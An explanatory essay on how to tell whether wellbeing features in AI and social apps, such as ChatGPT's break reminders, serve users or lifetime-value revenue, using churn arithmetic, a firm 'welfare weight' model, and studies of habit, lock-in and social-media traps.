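# Telling user protection apart from lifetime-value optimisation in AI products

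## Why can the same feature protect users and raise revenue?

Many apps that run on machine learning now have features that firms present as protection for users, often called wellbeing features. A video app suggests a break after an hour of scrolling, a chatbot changes its manner when a user sounds distressed, and a social network sends one notification where it used to send ten. These features may well protect users, but they may also earn more money by keeping customers longer, and the two purposes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Whether a feature helps users is a separate question from why the firm built it, because a firm that thinks only of profit can still help its users, and a sincere firm can ship a reminder that everybody dismisses.

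OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) shows how close user protection and lifetime-value optimisation can be. OpenAI wrote that it does not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also watches "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because it takes this as a sign that the product is useful enough to come back to. The same post announced a break reminder. During a long session, users see a pop-up noting that they have been chatting a while and asking whether this is a good time for a break, with buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI promised to keep tuning when and how the reminders appear so that they feel natural and helpful, but did not say which measure it would tune them against.

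### What firms count

Firms that run online products measure engagement and retention. Engagement is what users do inside a product, such as clicking, sending messages or watching videos, and how long their sessions last. Retention is whether users keep coming back. Firms often track it by counting daily, weekly or monthly active users, the people who use the product at least once in that period. Churn is the share of users who leave in a given period. If 95% of this month's users are still using the product next month, monthly churn is 5%.

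In these terms, OpenAI set engagement aside and kept retention. That is a real choice, but much of the industry already takes the same position. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It classes daily active users as a retention-based metric, and its model problem is to predict how a change in ranking will affect daily active users over six months, given only seven days of clicks, likes and return visits. It notes that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change would be to the language model or its standing instructions. The participants all agreed that platforms put long-term business outcomes first, which is what a firm does when it cares more about keeping users next year than about how many minutes they spend today.

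OpenAI's explanation may still be true, since people do return to useful tools. But they also return to things out of habit, and a count of active users cannot separate the two. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. Friar wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, which "strengthens the economics of the platform". OpenAI had made the same link in gentler terms in the August post, where it wrote that a user whom ChatGPT helps will want more from it and will "subscribe for the long haul". OpenAI's position is that its interests and the user's coincide. If so, a feature that serves one will serve the other, and nobody can infer the motive from the feature.

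Firms run experiments to find out how a feature affects these numbers. An A/B test randomly gives users different versions of a product and compares the results. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months. That is too short to observe the outcomes the firms care about most, so they extrapolate. Some also measure a change's lasting effect with a long-term holdout, a random group that goes without the change for months or years while everyone else has it. Holdouts are expensive to maintain, so platforms typically reserve them for their most important changes. The workshop's participants described estimated effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside judgements about drawbacks and benefits that the aggregate metrics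 miss, which leaves room for concern about both users and lawsuits.

Three kinds of product collect these numbers, in somewhat different settings. A recommender system chooses and ranks what each user sees next, as in a video feed or a list of suggested films. A general assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions and carries out tasks. A companion app sells a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes companions by their persistent character and continuing relationship with the user, whereas an assistant's session ends once it has answered. The two can overlap. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some ChatGPT users wrote that they had lost their only friend.

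### A break reminder in figures

What ties retention to money is lifetime value, the profit a firm expects from a user over the whole time the user stays. The simplest version is a single division:

**lifetime value = monthly margin / monthly churn**

The margin, m, is what a user brings in each month after the costs of serving that user. If monthly churn is c, the firm collects m in the first month, and the chance that the user is still there is 1 − c in the second month, (1 − c)² in the third, and so on. The expected total is therefore m + m(1 − c) + m(1 − c)² + …, which adds up to m / c. The average stay is 1 / c months, or 20 months at 5% churn.

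The formula holds only if margin and churn stay the same from month to month, customers who leave never return, and a dollar in three years is worth as much as a dollar today. These are strong assumptions. Long-standing customers, for example, are generally less likely to leave, so *e-Profits* (2025), a paper on predicting which customers will leave, estimates retention separately by how long each customer has stayed. *Predicting Customer Lifetime Value in Free-to-Play Games* (2022) describes a related method, in which game makers fit a curve to the share of players still active on each day after joining and combine it with the average revenue per daily active user. Each day a player returns therefore counts directly towards that player's calculated value. The simple division is cruder, but it has the same structure and anyone can check it by hand.

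Suppose an app earns a margin of $5.00 a month from each user and loses 5% of its users every month, so a user is worth $100 on average. A break reminder would cut the monthly margin to $4.75 because people would spend less time in the app. It would also reduce churn, since fewer people would tire of the app and delete it. Whether the reminder makes a user worth more to the firm depends on how far churn falls.

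| | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Average stay | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | $5.00 | 5.0% | 20.0 months | $100.00 |
| Reminder, large effect on churn | $4.75 | 4.5% | 22.2 months | $105.56 |
| Reminder, small effect on churn | $4.75 | 4.9% | 20.4 months | $96.94 |
| Reminder, break-even | $4.75 | 4.75% | 21.1 months | $100.00 |

The reminder pays if it cuts churn by a larger proportion than it cuts the margin. In the table, the margin drops by a twentieth, so churn must fall from 5% to below 4.75%. If the firm discounts future income, it needs a slightly larger cut in churn, because the loss starts at once and the gain comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a month, churn must fall below 4.7%.

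These differences are small, but a platform with tens of millions of users can easily measure them. An A/B test needs about 110,000 users in each arm to distinguish 4.5% churn from 4.75% in a single month at the usual statistical thresholds. A small companion app may never have enough users to find out which row of the table applies to it.

If an auditor finds that the firm shipped the reminder and churn fell to 4.5%, the auditor can't tell from the launch whether the firm is devoted to its users or interested only in their money. Either kind of firm would have shipped it, the latter for the extra $5.56 per user. In the small-effect version, the reminder costs the firm $3.06 per user, so a firm that knew this and shipped it anyway must have wanted something other than lifetime value as the formula counts it. It might have wanted to do right by its users, or to have less trouble with regulators.

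The formula also has no term for how users fare, so lifetime value is $105.56 whatever the reason for the fall in churn. People might stay because they sleep better and resent the app less. They might also stay with a product that does them no good because a courteous pop-up persuades them that the app is on their side.

### Why less time in the app is weak evidence

Shorter sessions don't necessarily lower lifetime value, though OpenAI's post can give that impression when it calls less time in the product, in many cases, "a sign it worked". Session length isn't in the formula and matters only if it changes the margin or churn. Its effect on the margin depends on how the product makes money. If the product relies on adverts, a shorter session usually means fewer of them, and the margin drops as it did in the example. If users pay a flat monthly fee, a shorter session loses no revenue and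 saves some computing. If the margin stays at $5.00 and the reminder has only its small effect, with churn at 4.9%, lifetime value rises by $2.04 per user to $102.04, whereas the firm that relies on adverts loses $3.06 per user with the same effect on churn.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made much the same argument to Heath that August in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for The Verge. Turley said OpenAI has no "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend" in the product, since it is free and people who like it subscribe. He mentioned the new overuse notifications and said OpenAI can afford to do such things. His argument gives some reason to expect decent behaviour, because a firm that gains nothing from extra hours has less reason to chase them. But it also weakens the case that the notifications were a sacrifice, because OpenAI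 gave up little if the lost minutes were worth little to it.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test adverts for American adults on its free and cheapest paid tiers, and repeated its pledge: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." With adverts, an extra conversation can bring in extra money, so keeping the pledge can now mean giving up revenue.

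A well-timed stop can also improve retention. If a reminder gets someone to close the app at eleven at night and they open it again at breakfast, they count as active on both days. Without the reminder, they might scroll until three, feel wretched and delete the app. The reminder reduces time spent that night, but it probably does the person some good and raises the number of daily active users, so even a purely commercial firm would welcome it.

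### Who asks, and what hangs on the answer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has begun to ask about both purposes at once. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to provide information about their chatbots, including what they do to limit harm to children and how they "monetize user engagement". The orders were part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. In 2026, however, the agency confirmed a further investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*.

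In February 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok's design, including its endless feed, could push people into an "autopilot mode" and so breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the parent company, ByteDance, could face a fine of up to 6% of its global turnover, and that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Facebook and Instagram received similar preliminary findings in July and could face up to $12 billion in fines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*. A platform facing such a fine can point to its break reminders and time limits, and the regulator must then decide how much credit they deserve. That decision should rest mainly on how the features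 affect users. The firm's motive matters when the regulator decides whether to trust it to run the remedy by itself.

Courts examine a firm's reasons more directly. In *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, Mills (2026) counted settlements in five wrongful-death cases involving companion platforms and noted that California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act. When such a case depends on what a firm knew and why it chose one design over another, the firm can cite a wellbeing feature as evidence of care, while the plaintiff can cite the same feature as evidence that the firm had seen the danger.

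Outside researchers want to know whether a published success will carry over to other products, but they mostly see the features without the experiments behind them. Sigerson and colleagues concede that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

A firm's motive for keeping a feature helps its safety staff predict whether the feature will last. Suppose they won approval for the break reminder by arguing that it cut churn to 4.5%. A year later, users have grown used to it, a new test puts churn at 4.9%, and the reminder now costs the firm $3.06 per user. If the firm kept the reminder only for the money, it will remove it, however much good the reminder still does, and safety staff who never made any other case for it will have no argument left for keeping it.

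## What would it mean for a feature to exist for the user's sake?

A firm that presents a break reminder as built for its users could be making a claim about effect (the reminder leaves users better off), motive (somebody at the firm built it to help), or commitment (the firm would keep it even if the reminder lost money). People often confuse these claims, but each can be true without the other two.

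If a firm ships the reminder only to reduce churn and its users do sleep better, the feature has the effect without the motive or the commitment. A feature has only the motive when a designer dims the screen after ten out of worry about teenagers' sleep, but they stay up just as late and the company would drop the dimming if it reduced revenue at all. Commitment alone is rarer, but a founder who finds red notification badges ugly might ban them and keep the ban even though it loses money every month and users open the app as often as before.

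### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a merchant who charges everyone, including children, the same price. The customers get honest service, but Kant thought this was not enough to show that the merchant acted from honesty, because where there is plenty of trade "his advantage required it". A customer could watch the shop for a year without learning the merchant's motive, since an honest merchant and a self-interested one would charge the same prices. The customer would need to see what the merchant charges a stranger's child on the day before the shop closes for good, when overcharging can no longer lose him business.

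Kant's standard is stricter than an auditor needs. He denied moral worth even to helping others because one enjoys it, since he counted enjoyment as an inclination and thought only acting from duty had moral worth. For judging a product, it is enough that someone built the feature because it would be good for users, whether out of duty or affection. Even then, Kant doubted that people can be certain of any motive, including their own, because it rests on inner principles "which one does not see". Commitment is easier to investigate because it concerns what a firm would do at a given price, and launch decisions can provide evidence of that.

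### The welfare weight

A firm may accept a small loss for its users' sake but refuse a large one, so we need a scale to measure its commitment to them. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, use one for individuals. They assume that socially responsible people multiply other people's welfare by a weight between 0 and 1 and add the result to their own payoff. In their example, a COVID-19 vaccination is worth 20 to a doctor and 100 to the people the doctor might otherwise infect. If it costs less than 20, even a selfish doctor gets it. If it costs 30, only doctors with a weight above 0.1 do, because the weighted benefit to others has to exceed the remaining 10.

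The same rule can describe a launch decision. A firm ships a change when

**(change in lifetime value) + w × (change in user welfare) > 0**

Here w is the welfare weight, the amount of lifetime value the firm will give up for one unit of user welfare. The changes in lifetime value and user welfare are those the firm expects when it decides. For the arithmetic, we can measure the change in welfare as the amount an average user would, on reflection, pay for it, so that both terms are in dollars per user. This leaves open what user welfare consists of. A firm with w = 0 considers only lifetime value, while a firm with w = 1 gives a dollar of user welfare the same weight as a dollar of lifetime value.

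Suppose users value the break reminder at $10 each. The firm is also considering late-night notifications, which would earn it $2 per user and which users would pay $10 to avoid.

| Change | Lifetime value | User welfare | The firm ships it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder, large effect on churn | +$5.56 | +$10 | w is above −0.56 |
| Reminder, small effect on churn | −$3.06 | +$10 | w is above 0.31 |
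| Late-night notifications | +$2.00 | −$10 | w is below 0.20 |
| Update that crashes the app | −$2.00 | −$10 | w is below −0.20 |

Any firm that isn't actively hostile to its users will ship the profitable reminder and hold back the update that crashes the app, so neither decision distinguishes a firm with w = 0 from one with w = 1. The unprofitable reminder and the notifications do, because they are conflict cases, where user welfare and lifetime value favour opposite choices. Only launch decisions in conflict cases show how much a firm cares about its users.

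Even a conflict case only puts a bound on w. Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, apply the same formula to people. In their example, someone who won't hand over a coat on a cold night might value their own warmth slightly more than the other person's, or might want the other person to be cold. Similarly, a firm that rejects the $3.06 reminder could have a w of 0 or of 0.3, and at 0.3 it would still have shipped a reminder that cost it $2. If it also rejects the notifications, its w must lie between 0.20 and 0.31, and further decisions would narrow the range. Asking how much a firm would pay to keep a feature therefore makes more sense than asking whether the feature is "really" for users.

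Because the formula uses expectations, judging a firm's motives by a feature's results can mislead. If a firm expected the reminder to make money but lost $3.06 per user, launching it showed no special concern for users, though keeping it once the loss was clear might. A high w also doesn't guarantee that users benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to maximise user welfare but infers what people want from what they click and watch. People sometimes choose things they don't want, so the platform can serve them badly even when it is trying to help. In the formula, its w is high but its estimate of user welfare is wrong.

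Firms can also decline to look at the cost. In the online experiments reported in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) found that helping without first checking the personal cost is a sign of trustworthiness, though their evidence was mixed on whether observers trust such helpers more. A firm that exempts its distress responses from revenue tests may be giving a similar sign, but this is a guess because the experiments dealt with individuals. An auditor of such a firm would also have no cost figure to put into the formula.

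### Mixed motives, sincere teams and outside pressure

Most features probably have several motives behind them. Meta's Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts, is unusually well documented because the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents in 2021. According to a 2023 working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, Meta wanted to relieve teenagers' anxiety about likes, and also to signal that it "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation. In Instagram's test, revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and users who tried the feature noticed good effects on themselves and others. Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching it on Instagram, citing warm responses from policymakers, the press and academics, but called the decision "a judgment call". They advised against launching it on Facebook. Instagram released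 it in May 2021, 14 months later than planned, and left it off by default.

Instagram let users choose whether to hide like counts. It said that hiding them helped some people and annoyed others, who use the counts to see what is popular. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also told reporters that hiding likes had affected how people felt much less than the company expected, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. The working paper interprets Instagram's decision as a firm protecting its revenue while being seen to act.

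How committed the firm appears to be to its users depends on how much hiding likes helped them, which is disputed. If it helped them a lot, a firm that held back to save about 1% of revenue has a low w, but if it helped them little, a firm with quite a high w might have made the same choice. Teenagers made up about 5% of Facebook's users, and older users in the Facebook test cared little about likes, so even a substantial benefit to teenagers would barely change the platform-wide average. An auditor who worries about a vulnerable minority has to calculate the change in welfare for that group separately.

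The formula also cannot separate concern for teenagers from concern for Meta's reputation. Qi and colleagues treat a person's weight as the sum of several forces, including social norms, reputation and direct concern for others. A firm's w likewise summarises how it treats users without showing why. If an auditor can estimate what the good press was worth to Meta, that amount belongs with the change in lifetime value, and the auditor can then check whether the launch still needed a positive w to go ahead.

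Motives can also differ between a team and the firm that employs it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, safety and transparency of AI products. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. To win over their leaders, staff commonly point to long-term commercial benefits such as customer trust and lower legal risk. A team that cares mainly about users may therefore write a memo defending a break reminder entirely in terms of churn, because it knows what its managers will approve.

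If the managers approve only what pays, the firm's decisions have a w of zero, however sincere the team is. The team still does some good by looking for profitable changes that also help people. Deng and colleagues also found that many practitioners expect profit-based arguments to bring surface compliance more often than real change.

Legal pressure changes what is profitable without changing w. If dropping the $3.06 reminder would expose the firm to expected fines of $4 per user, even a firm with w = 0 would keep it. Deng and colleagues describe regulation, including laws not yet in force, as a powerful way to get companies to invest in this work. A protection adopted under such pressure can work well, and it may outlast one that depends on a well-meaning founder, provided the regulator keeps enforcing the rule. But it isn't evidence that the firm would give up money for its users. To infer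 w, an auditor first has to include expected fines, damages and bad press in the commercial calculation. Knowing that the firm acted before the law passed doesn't help much, since it may have hoped to prevent the law.

### Does the motive matter if users benefit?

A user who sleeps well because of a reminder is just as rested if the firm built it to reduce churn. Mill gave the general form of this objection in the chapter *What Utilitarianism Is* of *Utilitarianism*, where he wrote that a person who saves someone from drowning does right "whether his motive be duty, or the hope of being paid". On this view, an auditor should measure effects and ignore motives. Kant's doubts strengthen the objection, because an auditor who can never establish a motive may be wasting time trying. The objection is also practical, because a regulator that makes protection profitable can get it from every firm,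 including those that don't care about their users.

In a footnote to the same passage, however, Mill wrote that a motive makes a great difference to our judgement of the agent, especially when it indicates a disposition from which useful or hurtful actions are likely to arise. An auditor who has to predict whether a firm will keep protecting its users needs to know about that kind of disposition. Kant made a similar prediction in harsher terms, calling right conduct done for the wrong reason "contingent and precarious".

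The philosopher Philip Pettit develops this point in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). As Hurley explains in a review of the book, an opportunist and an honest person may both tell you the truth today, but you can rely only on the honest person, because the opportunist will deceive you whenever that becomes useful. Hurley objects that reliability can't be all we value in other people, since a stranger conditioned to favour you would not become your friend as a result. That is a fair criticism of a theory of friendship, but it matters less here, because people who use a video app mostly need its protections to be reliable.

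A change of business model would reveal the difference between two firms that had offered their users the same protection until then. The reminder with a small effect on churn made money on a flat monthly fee but lost $3.06 per user with adverts. A firm with w = 0 therefore ships it while it depends on subscriptions and removes it after switching to adverts. A firm with w = 0.4 keeps it after the switch, because 0.4 × $10 is $4, which is more than the loss.

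Motive also affects which protections a firm never builds. Suppose ten features are each worth $10 to a user, and five of them earn the firm a little while the other five cost it $1 each. A firm that gives no weight to user benefit (w = 0) builds only the five profitable ones, while a firm with w = 0.2 builds all ten. An auditor who examines only the features that shipped would find no fault with either firm, although the purely commercial firm's users go without protections worth $50 to each of them. The gap could be large in practice. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI, contends that a firm cannot charge a premium to cover the cost of safety teams and ethics boards.

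Outsiders rarely learn about protections that a firm turned down, so they usually can't weigh its reasons. The Shorenstein Center's paper, drawing on reporting by CNN, describes two refusals at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg rejected a 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters, despite support from several senior executives, and in 2021 turned down a request for more investment against addiction, self-harm and bullying because staffing was "too constrained". Neither refusal proves a low w, since a chief executive may doubt that a proposal would help or may think the staff are more useful elsewhere.

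This reply doesn't answer the objection in every case. A regulator needs only evidence of a reminder's effects to judge what it did last year. If a law fixes a firm's incentives for the next ten years, motive also adds little to a forecast of the firm's conduct. A well-meaning firm can do worse by its users than a greedy competitor that has learned from long experiments that exhausted people leave. The reply values motive only as a way to predict conduct, so a regulator that can require a protection by law and check that the firm provides it has little need to know why the firm complies.

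## Why can a user who keeps coming back be worse off?

To infer a firm's welfare weight, an auditor needs a figure for how much a feature helps or hurts users. Firms already have one candidate, retention, and OpenAI treats regular return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This is reasonable, because nobody has to open an app, most apps are easy to delete, and people know more about their own lives than an auditor does. If they are still using a product after a year, it probably helps them. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. The inference works better for retention than for clicks, since a misleading headline can get one click but is unlikely to bring someone back every day for a year.

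Inferring that returning users are better off depends on four assumptions. People must open the app because, on reflection, they want to. The users whose decisions change the retention figure must fare much like other users. Leaving must be easy, and other people's use of the app must not make life worse for those without it. Each assumption holds for only some products.

### Temptation and habit

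*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* introduces its model with the example of a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when some guests were hoping the host would take it away. In the model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen and a reflective self that decides whether to open the app. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's own.

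The user watches one item after another. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. The item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness".

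A visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self enjoys 1 / (1 − q) items on average, at a net gain of v − W each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on for another p / (1 − p) items, each of which wastes time worth W. Adding the phases gives:

**net benefit of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)**

**items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)**

If p is zero, there is no second phase, and a user who stays longer because the content holds their interest also benefits more. If p is above zero, a longer visit may only mean that the user found it harder to stop. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

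| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net benefit per visit | Does the user return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | No, because a visit would cost 1.5 more than it gave |

A platform that judged its content by session length would see steady improvement down to the fourth row, and then the user would quit. The paper proves that when only moreishness varies, the value of p that maximises session length (10/11 in this example) leaves the user with no net benefit. Tracking retention would not reveal the loss any earlier, because the user comes back in all of the first four rows, even after losing nine tenths of the benefit.

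In this model, returning users are worse off than they would be with a less moreish version of the app. They are never worse off than they would be without the app, because their reflective self would stay away if they were. But they can be if they open the app out of habit or misjudge how long they will stay. If the content that grips people is also more valuable to them, making the app more moreish raises both session length and benefit for a while before the two diverge.

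In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a recommender system that learns from behaviour will mostly learn to provoke them, which pushes it towards content that leaves people wanting more.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a field experiment from 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which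 suggests that using these apps today makes people use them more later.

The researchers also gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone whose behaviour already matched their wishes would have no reason to pay for limits on their own use.

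Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use the apps in future, so the reflective self may predict less accurately than it does in the theoretical model.

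The 89% is probably higher than an ordinary product would achieve, because the surveys guided participants through choosing limits that matched their stated goals. The participants were also volunteers, although reweighting the sample to resemble the American population raises the estimate of overuse. The experiment predates much of the growth in short video.

People can overuse a product this much and still benefit greatly from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users. By these figures, the typical returning user spends too long on a product that still benefits them, and would be better off with a version that was easier to stop using.

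### The user on the verge of leaving

The economist Michael Spence identified a different problem in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) that arises even if everyone has perfect self-control. A monopolist that improves its product can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one who is barely willing to buy. It therefore chooses quality to suit that customer. The benefit to customers as a whole depends on what the improvement is worth to the average customer, who may want something different.

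Free apps have no price to raise, but a firm that uses churn to guide its decisions has a similar incentive. It learns what matters to users who are close to leaving, but little about those who would stay anyway. For example, an app might have 100 users, of whom 90 get $20 of benefit a month and ten get almost nothing and are about to delete it. The firm introduces a more insistent feed. The ten find it livelier and each gain $2 a month, so they stay. The other 90 find it tiring and each lose $8 a month, but they stay too because they still get $12. The firm keeps ten more users, but total benefit falls by $700 a month.

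The more users value a product, the more harm a firm can do without losing them. In *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026) study how much users value Facebook and Instagram. In June 2023, they ran a four-week experiment with 3,500 Facebook users and 2,768 Instagram users. Half of each group could earn $4 for every hour they cut from their use of the app. From the second week, those offered the money spent 56 minutes a day less on Facebook and 35 minutes less on Instagram than the control groups. From these responses, the researchers estimate that Facebook is worth $3.37 a day to the average user and Instagram $2.10, after subtracting the nuisance of adverts.

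They then compared these responses with a second experiment, in which Meta has kept a random group of users free of adverts since 2013. People in that group spend only 9% more time on Facebook and 4% more on Instagram than those who see adverts. Yet the adverts bother the average Facebook user about as much as a charge of 68 cents a day would, so a real drawback for users barely affects how much they use the product. A wellbeing problem that was equally bad for them could be just as hard to see in the usage figures.

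The researchers worked for Meta in its antitrust case against the FTC, though Meta did not fund the paper. Their method also measures demand (how much money it takes to change people's behaviour) rather than how people feel. If temptation accounts for part of that demand, as Allcott and colleagues found, then $3.37 is too high by the standard users themselves would apply on reflection.

Catering to marginal users can also help everyone if the people about to leave are the ones the product exhausts. Companies run long experiments partly to find out whether this is true.

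Retention figures are least useful for detecting rare, severe harm. Suppose an app with 5% monthly churn makes one user in 200 seriously unwell, and half of them quit within the month. Churn rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in an app with few users. The firm counts the other half as retained users, although they are still unwell.

### What it costs to leave

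People may also stay with a product they would not choose if they were starting now. Suppose a rival photo service would be worth $5 a month more to someone, but switching would mean losing albums, contacts and shared comments that they would pay $200 to keep. They would need 40 months to recover the loss, so they sensibly stay. Economists call this lock-in. The firm can let its service fall $5 a month behind the rival without losing this customer, who looks the same in the retention figures as one who loves the product. An assistant that has learned about the user's affairs over time is similarly hard to leave, as is a companion the user has become attached to.

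Someone who leaves a social network mainly loses access to the people on it. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, using the proposed American ban on TikTok. They found that people valued other social apps more if everyone had to leave TikTok than if they alone had to. A person who leaves alone can install a rival app in a minute, but their friends will still be on TikTok.

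In the experiment by Goodman and colleagues, only 6% of the time that people took away from Facebook went to Instagram and Snapchat. Another 39% went to life away from the phone, and games gained more than any other type of app. But the participants cut back while nearly everyone they knew carried on as before, so the small shift to rival networks may not mean that people regard them as poor replacements. The result might be different if whole groups of friends moved together.

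### Staying because everyone else does

Some people wish an app didn't exist, but use it because being the only one without it would be worse. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) calls this a product market trap. A person's wellbeing is defined as zero if nobody has the app, N if others have it and they don't, and U if they use it along with everyone else. The person is in a trap when U is greater than N, so they use the app, but below zero, so they would prefer that nobody had it. This involves no lapse of self-control, since joining is the best choice for anyone who can't change what the others do.

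To find out whether such traps exist, the researchers recruited American college students in the summer of 2023 and asked how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer generated an offer, and students selected for the study would receive it only if their answers showed they would accept it, so they had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The researchers then asked the same question again, this time assuming they were also asking all other participating students at the university to deactivate. Finally, the students said whether they would want everyone's account deactivated, including their own, and at what price.

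| Four weeks without the app | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if the others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average user would pay $24 for nobody on campus to have TikTok, but an analyst who had only the first row would conclude that it does its users a great deal of good. Putting the two averages into the definition gives a U of −$24 and an N of about −$79, because using TikTok is worth $55 more than being without it while others have it. Most of what looks like enjoyment of TikTok would then be relief at not being left out. These estimates are rough because the calculation treats the deactivation of participating students' accounts as if TikTok had vanished.

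Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, found that 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would also pay to have it switched off. Fear of missing out was the most common main reason users gave for staying, at 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram.

The deactivation study's sample is a serious weakness. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. Most participants were women, and students on one campus share a social life that older users may not have. Many participants also doubted that the mass deactivation would happen, though those who thought it more likely valued the apps' existence even less.

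Another possible explanation is that students dislike technology companies, or other people staring at their phones. To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users valued these apps less when everyone would lose them, but still placed a large positive value on them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. The retention defence is therefore strong for maps, since hardly anyone uses them to keep up with friends.

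The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. Instagram looks worse on that question, but the payment question showed a larger loss for TikTok. This may be partly because the payment question covered four weeks on campus, while the direct question covered the whole world. A regulator would be unwise to rely on either percentage alone.

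These traps also let firms raise retention by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. The stigma attached to green may sell iPhones without making the phone any better. If a social app started telling people who had left what their friends had posted since, more of them might return, and the firm's dashboard would show the same improvement as if the firm had made the app more enjoyable.

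### Three standards of user welfare

If retention is unreliable, an auditor needs another standard for judging how well off users are. The three main candidates are reflective preference, reported wellbeing and measured harm. Reflective preference is what users want after careful thought, as shown by the limits they set for themselves or the money they would pay to change their own behaviour. Reported wellbeing is how users say they feel, usually in surveys about happiness, anxiety or satisfaction with life. Measured harm is damage that an outsider can check, such as an injury, a diagnosed illness or hours of lost sleep recorded by a tracker.

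The limit-setting tool tested by Allcott and colleagues shows how these measures can disagree. It clearly succeeded by reflective preference, since 89% of people used it and they would pay to keep it. Reported wellbeing rose by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. The researchers did not measure harm in the strict sense, but they did ask about symptoms. Participants reported less compulsive use, on a scale that included losing sleep because of the phone, but their answers about depression and anxiety did not change detectably.

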